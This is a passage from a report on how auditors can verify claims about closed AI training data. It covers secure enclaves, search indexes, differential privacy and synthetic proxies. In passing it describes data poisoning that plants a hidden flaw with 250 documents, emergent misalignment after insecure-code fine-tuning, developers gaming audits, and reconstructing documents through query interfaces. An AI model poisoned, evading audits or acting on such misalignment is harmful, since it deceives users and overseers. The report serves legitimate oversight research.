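If the developer runs the enclave, it doesn't have to give anyone else a copy of the corpus, which avoids many of the copyright and security problems. But the developer also controls the machines, software and logs, which is how OpenAI came to erase the publishers' search results.

An independent body would have less reason to hinder an audit. But it would need its own copy of the corpus and a legal right to hold it, and the extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

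OpenSAFELY offers a compromise in which patient records stay with the companies that already hold them, Oxford researchers build the software, and the health service decides which projects to approve. An AI developer could similarly keep the corpus on its own servers while a university or government institute managed the auditors' accounts, kept the logs and reviewed the outputs. The developer would still control the hardware, so auditors would need a way to confirm that their programs ran as written and on the right data. OpenMined names this as a problem for future work.

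The independent body would also need reliable funding, which both HathiTrust's capsules and OpenSAFELY have sometimes lacked. A fee from every developer whose model had to undergo an audit would be more reliable than grants, as long as developers could not withhold it after a critical report.

### Evidence that cannot leave

Output review can prevent auditors from publishing their best evidence. If an auditor finds 250 documents that teach a model to deceive its users, the most convincing proof is the documents' text, but reviewers might block its release as copyrighted, private or dangerous. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* also forbids researchers from describing unreleased results aloud or copying them onto paper.

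Statistical enclaves can also have rules that block numbers an audit needs. They often withhold counts below about ten, because people in very small groups may be identifiable. But a small count may be a safety auditor's main finding, for example that a corpus contains three copies of a secret test.

Reviewers of training data would therefore need different rules. HathiTrust's policy on short excerpts is a good starting point for copyrighted text, because a few words in context can show what a document is about without replacing it. For text that is too private or dangerous to quote, the auditor could publish a description and a count. The enclave could then preserve the documents, with their file names and line numbers, so that a second auditor or a regulator could check the findings there.

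A developer that reviews an audit's results before the evaluator sees them has a reason to hold back embarrassing findings. In OpenMined's demonstration, the organization playing the developer reviewed the results first. OpenSAFELY's two checkers have no such conflict of interest, and an audit could use independent checkers too.

Trained models are especially hard to review. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for researchers* warns that checkers may refuse to release a model file if it is too large to assess. A model retrained during an audit would have billions of parameters and might have memorized private text, so it would almost certainly have to stay inside the enclave. The auditor could take out only the model's test results.

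### When the developer can watch the auditor

Developers want to know what auditors do in an enclave, partly to make sure that nobody copies the data. Auditors may have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict the mutual privacy problem. It occurs when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

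P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner needs from the evaluator. P_M overlaps with R_E, and P_E overlaps with R_M, so each side needs some information that the other wants to keep private. In an audit of training data, the evaluator needs to search the owner's private corpus, and the owner needs to know that the evaluator's private search program is safe to run.

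To check whether a corpus contains the questions from a secret test of dangerous abilities, an auditor has to bring the questions into the enclave and search for them. If the developer can read the search program, it can also read the questions and could train its next model on them, which would make the test useless.

A developer that knows what auditors look for could also fix only what they check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars used signs such as speed and steering wheel position to detect official tests, and reduced their emissions controls the rest of the time. Volkswagen might not have managed this if it had known less about the test. Similarly, a developer that saw an auditor's list of search terms could delete the documents containing those terms and leave equally harmful ones that used different words.

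Remote execution makes this problem worse if the developer reviews the code. Bucknall and colleagues criticize an earlier proposal for this reason, because it required the model's owner to view and approve every audit program. They discuss three possible solutions:

- A trusted intermediary could see both sides' information and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.
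- Cryptography could prove facts about an audit without revealing its details. Work so far has protected the model's owner, and the paper's authors knew of none that could guarantee to evaluators that an owner was not logging their queries.
- Special hardware could run the evaluator's program on the owner's data while hiding each from the other side. An early trial could only run standard tests on a model, and it revealed the model's design to the evaluator.

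OpenMined has also reported on a trial with a commercial model, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Both trials evaluated models, but searching a whole corpus would involve far more data.

Some people might object to any secret auditing because the public cannot judge an audit without seeing how it works. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling, but suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, or that only the most sensitive audits could stay private. Another objection is that developers can help auditors who share their plans. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could offer much of this help by giving evaluators more information about the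 model, without seeing the evaluators' methods.

An intermediary is the most practical choice today for an audit of training data. It could check that a search program was safe, run it and keep the search terms from the developer until the audit was over. The auditor could then publish the program so that others could examine it. OpenSAFELY similarly lets researchers keep their code private while they develop an analysis but requires them to publish it with the results. If they abandon the project, they must publish the code within 12 months of first running it on real patient records.

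## What can be verified by remote queries?

An auditor can use a remote query interface to check in seconds whether a corpus contains a particular test question. This doesn't show anyone the corpus, and the auditor may not need to enter an enclave. Queries work well for verifying that specific material is in the corpus and for many claims about its composition. They are weaker for verifying that material is absent, because an exact search misses reworded or translated text, and they cannot show that data caused a model's behavior.

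Most existing tools search open corpora, where nobody needs to hide the text. A developer that cannot share its data would have to limit what the answers to queries reveal, and an auditor would need some way to check those answers.

### Searching for an exact phrase

Reading trillions of tokens for every question would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses an index called a suffix array.

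1. A program lists every position in the corpus where a token begins.
2. It sorts the positions by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary sorts words.
3. Every occurrence of a phrase now sits in one unbroken stretch of the list. The program finds the two ends of that stretch by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them is the count.

For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each end takes only about 40 halvings.

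A match of a few words is weak evidence that a document was in the training data. Liu and colleagues took documents from outside a corpus of 360 billion tokens and measured how much of the text before each token also appeared in the corpus. The median was six tokens, so an auditor can expect a large corpus to contain short phrases from almost any document.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to less than half the size of the text, which made queries slower. They used it to search web data for items from 24 common AI tests. They cut each item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. In one 17-terabyte dataset, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were dirty, as were 40.1% of those from SQuAD, a reading test. Most dirty items in that dataset appeared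 with the correct answer. An auditor could run the same check on a test of dangerous abilities.

### Counting what a corpus contains

To check a claim about a corpus's composition, auditors need totals for the whole corpus. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) combined a search engine with programs that read every document and count features such as its length, the website it came from and any personal information it contains. They applied these tools to ten datasets and found that about half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates.

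Duplicates complicate claims about percentages. If medical pages make up 10% of a corpus but most are copies of one another, their share of the distinct documents could be much smaller. An auditor should ask for both percentages, especially since repetition makes a model more likely to memorize text.

A developer could also publish statistics for each document. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Extracted Features* provides them for 17.1 million library volumes, including books still in copyright. Each file lists how often every word occurs on each page, but not the order of the words. Underwood, Capitanu and colleagues (2015) used such counts to compile *Word Frequencies in English-Language Literature, 1700-1922*, which covers 101,948 volumes of fiction and 58,724 of poetry.

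Similar counts for a training corpus would let an auditor estimate how much of it concerns virology without reading the text. The auditor could not use them to confirm that the corpus contained a particular test question, because they don't record word order. The counts would also protect short texts poorly, because someone could often reassemble a ten-word chat message from its words.

### Tracing a model's answer

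Auditors often start with something a model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace for the Allen Institute's open models to find passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It searches the data from every training stage, keeps the longest and most distinctive passages, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. In one example, a model correctly solved a competition math problem, and OLMoTrace found one of its calculation steps in the post-training data.

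Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, but a match can suggest a possible cause to test.

### Sketches that contain no text

A developer can also publish a compact record of its corpus that can be used only to check whether a given piece of text is in it. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built such a record with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. For each piece of text, the program uses a formula to pick several positions in the row and sets those bits to one. To check a new piece, the program calculates its positions with the same formula. If any of those bits is still zero, the piece was never stored. If all are one, it probably was, although other pieces may have set the same bits by chance.

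Marone and Van Durme's filter for the Pile, an open dataset, stores pieces of 50 characters that do not overlap, so any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain one complete stored piece. The filter wrongly reports a match for about one in 1,000 pieces that are not in the Pile, but several false matches in a row are very unlikely. Marone and Van Durme tested it on text from the Pile and on newspaper articles written three years after the Pile was compiled, and it classified every one correctly. When they used it to check translation tests, they found a full document from a 2020 English–Inuktitut test in the Pile.

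| Tool | Corpus | Size of the index | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens in four datasets | 7 bytes per token | Under 0.02 seconds per count on 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | 44% of the text | 0.4 seconds for a short phrase, up to 25 for 1,000 characters |
| What's In My Big Data | 35 terabytes in ten datasets | About twice the text | Some counts need a pass over the whole corpus |
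| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | Uses an infini-gram index | 4.5 seconds per answer |
| Data Portraits | 0.9 terabytes (the Pile) | 3% of the text | 0.015 seconds per document |
| HathiTrust word counts | 17.1 million volumes | Published as a dataset | No queries; users download the files |

### What a closed developer would have to change

Computing power is not the main obstacle. Ten trillion tokens of English is about 40 terabytes of text. At the rates Xu and colleagues report, one large server could index that much in about 44 days, or 22 servers could do it in two. The index would take up about 18 terabytes. The developer would also need to index the fine-tuning data and keep a separate index for each version of the corpus.

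Infini-gram and OLMoTrace can show the documents behind a match, which a closed developer often could not lawfully do. To adapt these tools, the developer would have to change the answers they return more than the index they search. It could return only a count, or a score for each test question.

*StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an open model that writes code, describes two tools offered for searching the model's training data: a 26-gigabyte Bloom filter for quick checks and a full search index for following them up. A closed developer could release only the filter, as Marone and Van Durme suggest. This would also help with the mutual privacy problem, because auditors could check a secret test on their own computers without sending the questions to the developer. But the developer could no longer limit how many guesses anyone made.

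### Hash matching and LAION-5B

Hash matching uses two main types of digital fingerprint. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is meant to still match after small changes, such as resizing. Both let a computer find known abuse images without anyone viewing them.

The best-known example is David Thiel's search of LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links, which he described in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The AI researcher Alex Champandard had alerted Thiel to a link whose caption appeared to describe child abuse. Thiel's team at Stanford began work around September 2023.

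1. The team selected links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit. It sent them to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and compared them with known abuse images.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully view them. They confirmed real cases and rejected mistakes.
3. Starting from the confirmed images, the team searched the dataset for others with similar content. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
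4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organization, examined images that PhotoDNA had not flagged. The team sent those with the highest scores to the Canadian center, since they might be abuse images that nobody had cataloged.
5. The team compared the cryptographic hashes listed in the dataset with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse images in the United States.

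404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that the search found 3,226 suspected cases and that outside parties validated 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, so developers who downloaded the images earlier may have trained on more cases than the search found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION (2024) then compared the hashes of its images with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian center and the Internet Watch Foundation, and also used hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links.

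If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could have identified those links by comparing the old list with the new one. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, with 5.5 billion links.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images, but the bound covers only images its partners already knew about. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found. Hash matching cannot settle the disagreement because it cannot find an image missing from the list of known ones.

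### Why finding nothing proves little

If a complete index accurately reports zero matches for a phrase, that exact phrase is not in the corpus. This is stronger evidence than a random sample could provide, but the corpus may still contain the same information in another form.

An auditor who searches for a secret test question using pieces of 50 characters would miss a copy with one word changed in every 40 characters, though the question would still be easy to recognize. The auditor would also miss a French translation, a scanned page, or text in Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and numbers. The search by Xu and colleagues could miss a question because of a single capital letter.

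Software code has the same problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace performed far worse than a rival method on code with renamed variables once the snippets were longer than 15 tokens. Each new name interrupted an exact match, leaving short fragments that many files shared.

A search by cryptographic hash can also miss images that have been altered. Thiel gave LAION 3,114 hashes, but only 1,714 matched LAION's records. One possible reason is that some websites had resized or compressed their images between the two downloads, which would have changed the hashes.

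An auditor can also search for translations and paraphrases, or use a tool that searches by meaning. These steps catch more of the material but can never cover every version, so the auditor should report exactly what the search covered. For example, the auditor could write "We found no exact match for these 500 questions in English, French or Chinese," which someone else can check, rather than making the much larger claim that the corpus does not contain the test.

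### Rebuilding a text from small answers

An attacker can reconstruct a document through an interface that never displays one. Someone who knows the first few words of a newspaper article can ask which word follows them in the corpus, add it to the phrase and ask again. Once the phrase is long enough to appear only once in the corpus, there is one possible next word for each query.

Infini-gram can list the possible next tokens in about 0.2 seconds. A 1,000-word article has roughly 1,300 tokens, so an attacker could rebuild it in under five minutes. If the interface returned only counts, the attacker would have to guess each next word, which would take more queries but work the same way. Marone and Van Durme made this harder by storing pieces that do not overlap, so an attacker who has one piece must guess the next 50 characters all at once.

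A rate limit, which caps the number of queries per user, slows the attack but also hinders audits. Checking 1,000 test questions of 200 characters each could take about 25,000 queries, as many as an attacker needs to rebuild 19 articles. Letting the auditor submit whole questions and receive one score for each would be better. An attacker could still test guesses this way, but could not get a separate answer for each small piece of text.

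A second defense is to hide counts below about ten, as statistical enclaves often do. This stops the simplest attacks, since a distinctive phrase usually occurs only a few times. But an attacker can subtract one permitted count from another. Suppose 412 conversations mention diabetes, and 411 do when the attacker excludes a particular user. Both counts are well above ten, so neither is hidden, and the difference shows that the user has discussed diabetes.

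### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to every answer. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result. A method M satisfies the definition if, for every two corpora D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. An attacker who sees the result learns very little about whether the record is in the dataset.

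For counts, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large errors increasingly unlikely. The scale of the noise is

b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one record can change the count. If the interface counts documents and each record is one document, Δ is 1. At ε = 0.1, the scale is therefore 1 / 0.1 = 10, and 95% of answers fall within about 30 of the true count.

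If the true count is 250, the auditor will usually see a figure between 220 and 280 and can be confident that the documents exist. A true count of 3 can't be reliably distinguished from zero, because the interface would report 3 or more 50% of the time if the count were 3 and 37% of the time if it were zero. Auditors can therefore use differentially private queries to check composition claims about large categories, but not claims about rare documents.

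Each answer also weakens the protection. Under the basic rule, the ε values add up, so 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 10. At that level, one record could make a particular set of results about 22,000 times more likely, so the protection is very weak. More careful accounting gives a somewhat lower total but allows a small chance that the guarantee fails.

To answer 100 queries with a total of ε = 1, the developer would have to use ε = 0.01 for each. The noise would then have a scale of 100, and even a count of 250 would be hard to distinguish from zero. An auditor with a fixed total ε should therefore decide in advance which questions matter most.

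The developer must also decide what counts as a record. If each record is one document, a person who wrote 40 posts has much weaker protection than someone who wrote one. Protecting all 40 together would require 40 times as much noise. Duplicates cause the same problem, because removing one copy of an article leaves the others in the count.

An interface could add noise to counts from users' conversations but give exact answers about public test questions. A match on a test question reveals only that the corpus contains a text the auditor already has.

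### Checking answers from the developer's own interface

When the developer runs the interface, the auditor has to trust that the index covers the whole corpus and that nobody has changed the answers. An auditor with a secret test must also trust the developer not to save the questions. Random noise in the answers makes errors harder to detect, since a wrong answer may look like a correct one with noise added.

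Outsiders can easily misunderstand a result they cannot check, as happened when Amazon searched its own training data for abuse images. In the first half of 2025, the company sent NCMEC about 380,000 reports marked "Generative AI". The reports concerned possible matches with known images in data that Amazon had collected for training. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts how journalists and lawmakers took them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. The reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could not check them.

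Most of the matches were also wrong. Amazon had set its software to flag even doubtful cases. For all of 2025, Amazon counted 1,098,047 flagged items, and human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of them. An auditor who receives a count from an interface should therefore ask how the developer defined a match and how many matches a person reviewed.

Auditors can use planted test documents to check an interface directly. Before training, an independent body writes harmless, ordinary-looking documents that exist nowhere else and adds them to the corpus after the developer has finished filtering it. The developer doesn't know which documents they are. Later, an auditor searches for them, along with similar documents that the independent body wrote but never added. An accurate interface should return only the documents that were added.

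If the index leaves out a random fraction h of the corpus, the chance that it still contains all m planted documents is

P = (1 − h)ᵐ

If the index omits 5% of the corpus, the chance that an auditor will still find all 60 planted documents is about 4.6%. An auditor who finds all 60 can therefore be about 95% confident that the index omits less than 5% of the corpus. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 planted documents.

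This calculation assumes that any gaps in the index are random. A developer that removed only documents about viruses would pass if all the planted documents were about gardening. The independent body should write some planted documents that resemble what the auditor will look for, using harmless details. It should also spread the planted documents across the web text, fine-tuning examples and other parts of the corpus, since the developer might have indexed only some of them.

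An auditor cannot plant anything in a corpus that already exists, but can search it for long passages that other researchers have extracted from the model. If a search finds no trace of a book that the model can recite, the index either is incomplete or covers the wrong corpus. A successful search would not prove that the index matches the training data. Proving that requires other evidence, such as a cryptographic commitment that the developer made before training.

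## What can be verified with synthetic or open substitute data?

Substitute data can help an auditor form hypotheses about a closed corpus, but it can rarely verify a claim about it. A synthetic proxy, which the developer generates from the closed corpus, can reflect the corpus's topics and style fairly well. A similar open corpus, such as Olmo 3's training data, lets researchers run experiments on models whose training data anyone can inspect. Those experiments can show that a kind of data can cause a behavior, but not that it did so in a particular commercial model. Substitutes are of little use for checking claims about presence, absence or identity, because the auditor never examines the real data.

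### How to make a private synthetic corpus

The simplest way to make synthetic text is to fine-tune a language model on the real text and have it write new text of the same kind. But models memorize some of what they train on, so the new text could repeat someone's medical history. Developers can reduce this risk with differential privacy.

One approach is to fine-tune the generator privately, which Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, describe as a common method for text.

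1. A program calculates a separate gradient for each training example, as in data attribution.
2. It shortens, or "clips", any gradient above a set length, so that no single example can move the parameters far.
3. It combines the clipped gradients, adds random noise and updates the parameters.
4. After many rounds, the generator writes the synthetic corpus.

In symbols, each update uses

(clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise) / B

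where g₁ to g_B are the gradients of the B examples in that round. Private training needs more computing than ordinary training, about 5.3 times as much in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. It can work for pretraining too, at least on a small scale. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters whose developers pretrained it entirely with differential privacy at ε = 2.

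Private Evolution requires no training. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted it to text.

1. A language model writes a first set of samples from a general prompt, such as a request for restaurant reviews.
2. A program converts every private record and every sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each private record then votes for the sample closest to it.
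3. The program adds noise to the vote totals and picks samples in proportion to them.
4. The model rewrites the chosen samples, and the process repeats from step 2.

The model never receives the private records, so a developer can use any model that accepts prompts. However, the method depends on good first samples. *MAPLE* (2026) points out that if these are about pizza, rewriting them is unlikely to produce reviews of Japanese restaurants. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) is more positive about the quality of the results but agrees that the underlying model is crucial.

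With either method, an auditor can search the finished synthetic corpus as often as they like, because the developer uses the whole privacy budget to create it. A private query interface uses up some of its budget with every answer.

### How much of the corpus survives

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn facts from private synthetic text. They invented a world of Pokémon-like creatures, so that no model could already know the answers, and generated about 200,000 training documents describing it. Each fact in the main test appeared in about 200 documents. They ran a similar test on recent news, using facts that appeared in at least 200 articles. The table shows how many questions a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly after training on each version of the data.

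| Training data | Fictional creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real documents | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy protection | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text preserved most of the facts until the researchers added privacy protection. Even a very weak privacy guarantee (ε = 100) removed most of them. At ε = 10, training on the synthetic news left the model worse at answering questions than before. Private Evolution did no better. A smaller model trained on its output answered 0.2% of the questions about creatures, compared with 1.0% before training.

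The synthetic text generated with differential privacy still looked much like the original. On MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, the synthetic documents about creatures scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10. The private version kept the style, topics and structure of the original documents but lost their specific content. Liu and colleagues suggest that the specific content was lost partly because rare words, such as names, produce large gradients, which clipping reduces the most.

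From a proxy for preference data made with privacy protection, an auditor could learn that many conversations concern health, or that the preferred answers tend to be long and flattering. The proxy probably would not contain a particular test question or the phrase that triggers a hidden flaw. A high similarity score between the proxy and the real data does not show that the proxy preserves what the auditor is looking for. The developer could keep more detail by leaving out the privacy protection, but the proxy might then need the same security as the real data.

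Differentially private synthetic text also leaks some information about its sources. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, used text from three kinds of generator at five privacy levels to try to infer whether a given record had been in the original data. For unusual records, their best attacks had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 without privacy protection and 0.55 to 0.65 with it, where 0.5 is random guessing. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining risk, but these records varied by generator and between releases. A developer therefore can't eliminate this risk by removing records in advance, and would need to test each synthetic corpus before sharing it.

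### What the privacy guarantee hides

If one document causes a behavior, a strong privacy guarantee will hide that cause however good the generator is. Under this guarantee, adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. For example, if ε = 1 and a sign would appear in the synthetic corpus 1% of the time without the document, it can appear at most 2.7% of the time with it. An auditor looking for that sign will probably not see it, even if the document is in the real corpus.

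The limit for a group of documents follows by removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by another factor of e^ε, so if corpora D and D′ differ in k documents,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

For 250 documents at ε = 1, the factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee in practice gives the group no protection. Protecting all 250 documents as well as ε = 1 protects a single document would require ε = 0.004. Many practical generators also use δ, a small allowance for failure that the formula leaves out, and including δ makes the limit for groups even looser.

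The generator may fail to reproduce the group anyway. Each fact about the fictional creatures appeared in roughly one document in 1,000, and hardly any survived at ε = 10. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, 250 poisoned documents among about 220 million, or one in 880,000, were enough to plant a flaw in the model. Even a generator that reproduced these proportions exactly would write only about one poisoned document in a million.

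### Validation servers

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by developing an analysis on synthetic data and then having someone run the final version on the real data. Statisticians call this a validation server. It resembles remote execution on mock data, but synthetic records keep some of the real data's patterns, so researchers can explore them for ideas.

The US Census Bureau has run such a service for years. Its SIPP Synthetic Beta imitates confidential records that link an income survey to tax and benefit data. The bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page describes the process.

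1. The researcher applies with a short description of the project and a list of the variables it needs. The bureau generally expects to approve applications within five business days.
2. The researcher downloads the synthetic data and writes a program that runs on it without errors.
3. Census staff run the program on the confidential records.
4. Staff check that the results don't reveal anything about individuals, then email the approved results to the researcher.

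Validation is free and can take as little as seven business days, though staff process new requests only twice a month. Each project can validate only a limited number of results.

In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Census Bureau economists Stanley and Totty compared results from the synthetic and real records. Simple statistics, such as averages, had a median error of 8%. Across 94 estimates of relationships between variables, the synthetic data led to the same conclusion about 63% of the time, missed a real relationship 33% of the time, and showed a false or reversed one 4% of the time. Finding no relationship in the synthetic data was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

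The synthetic data did worst when researchers combined it with outside data that the bureau had not used to build it. Those results had almost nothing in common with results from the real records. An auditor who compared a synthetic corpus with a secret list of test questions could have the same problem, since the generator would not have been designed to preserve overlap between the real corpus and those questions.

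Between about 2007 and 2022, researchers used the synthetic records through a server at Cornell University. Vilhuber (2024), who helped run the server, reports in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* that it had about 300 registered users by the end, but that almost none of the published articles relied on the synthetic results themselves. Programs that worked on the synthetic data often failed on the real data, and staff had to fix them by hand or return them to the researchers. Vilhuber recommends containers, which package a program with the software it needs, so that researchers can confirm the program runs properly before anyone tries it on confidential data.

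The Cornell server closed in 2022, but the Census Bureau introduced a new process in July 2024 and was still offering validation in September 2026. The Bureau strongly urges researchers to validate results from the synthetic data before publishing them.

For an AI audit, a developer could supply 50,000 synthetic preference pairs. Suppose the auditor reads a few hundred, notices that the preferred answers often praise the user, and writes a program to detect such praise. An independent body then runs the program on the real pairs and finds praise in 14% of the preferred answers and 6% of the rejected ones. These figures would support a claim about what the real data contains even if the synthetic pairs resembled it poorly, as long as the program detected praise accurately. Stanley and Totty add that choosing a method before seeing the real results makes it harder to keep changing the analysis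 until something striking appears.

Some real data may also be safe to share. *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* (2025) argues that if the Census Bureau finds serious privacy weaknesses, it should develop targeted fixes that damage the data as little as possible. An AI developer could similarly give auditors real examples written by its own staff and replace only users' conversations with synthetic ones.

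### Open corpora as stand-ins

An auditor who gets nothing from the developer can still study open models and their data. But the open corpora that most resemble commercial ones often have the weakest legal basis. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) notes that the open license of Dolma, the series of datasets behind the Olmo models, covers the collection as a whole, while copyright in the individual documents stays with their authors.

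Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile to avoid this problem. It contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all meant to be in the public domain or openly licensed. The text includes research papers, patents, court decisions and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as older models trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. But the Common Pile leaves out most of the web and avoids AI-generated text, so an auditor couldn't use it alone to study how faults pass from one model to the next.

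Open data lets researchers trace a model's behavior to specific training examples. In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described an investigation by the interpretability company Goodfire. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested targeted changes to the data.

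The cause of a model's behavior can remain hidden even when its training data is public. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) looked for the source of Olmo 3's preferences for certain brands. In 260,000 preference pairs, it found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the brand the model favored. The preferences may have come indirectly from the AI models that judged many of the answers, since a judge's general taste could affect choices that have nothing to do with brands.

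### One experiment on 13 models

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it express violent and deceptive views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. Another AI model scored the answers, and the difference between the two copies' scores measured the effect of the insecure code. The researchers ran the experiment on each open model with two random seeds.

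GPT-4o again showed the effect, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one seed. Larger models were generally more susceptible, but the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is just as large, showed the effect with only one seed.

This experiment shows that a mechanism exists and roughly how its strength changes with scale. It also shows the danger of relying on a single substitute. An auditor who tested only a small open model could have concluded that insecure code was harmless, which would have been wrong for GPT-4o, and one who tested only DeepSeek-V3.1 could have wrongly assumed that every model would react the same way.

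Training settings mattered as well. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. Two developers could therefore get different results from the same data, so an auditor would need to know how a closed model was trained as well as what was in its data.

Most of these models' training data is not public, so differences in their earlier training could also have affected the results. Families of fully open models allow a cleaner comparison. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, announces five models trained with the same recipe, along with their data and 1,707 intermediate versions. A trend based on the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average test score to within 0.3 points. But the largest has only 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that consistently showed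 emergent misalignment. Harmful behavior also may not change with model size as smoothly as test scores do.

Open models can also help researchers develop tools for studying closed corpora. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how models store facts such as which city is a country's capital. It found that the more often the two names appeared together in the training data, the more likely a model was to store that type of fact in a simple, regular form. This pattern in the open model OLMo-7B was then used to estimate how often names appeared in the training data of GPT-J, another open model. About 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Some were much worse, such as an estimate of about 975,000 mentions of the constellation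 Boötes, when the true number was 2,817. An auditor with a closed model's weights could use this method to roughly check a claim about what the training data contains, but not to verify a percentage.

An auditor needs evidence from a closed model or its data to connect an open experiment to that model. Suppose experiments on open models show that flattering preference data makes a model endorse delusions and overpraise bad essays. The auditor could test the closed model for both behaviors and ask the developer to run a query measuring how much flattering data it used. If the model showed both behaviors and the query found a lot of flattering data, it would be more likely that the data caused the behaviors there too. Confirming this would still require retraining the closed model without that data.

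### Who owns synthetic text?

Kandpal and colleagues avoided AI-generated text partly because, as they wrote in 2025, it was not yet established whether someone could put an open license on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The problem is harder for a synthetic proxy, because its generator is meant to imitate a corpus full of protected works.

Copyright protects an author's wording, but not facts, topics or general style. A synthetic article is therefore unlikely to infringe if it shares only a topic and style with real articles, but repeating three paragraphs of a real article would copy protected wording. A close paraphrase might also infringe, because copyright owners control adaptations of their work. Sharing the generator may be riskier than sharing its text if other courts follow the Munich ruling on song lyrics.

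Differential privacy makes copying less likely but does not rule it out, because the generator could still learn a news story that hundreds of websites had republished. A low ε is not a legal defense, because a court would compare the synthetic text with the original. With Private Evolution, the model that generates the text never receives the closed corpus, but it may have memorized some of the same works during its own training.

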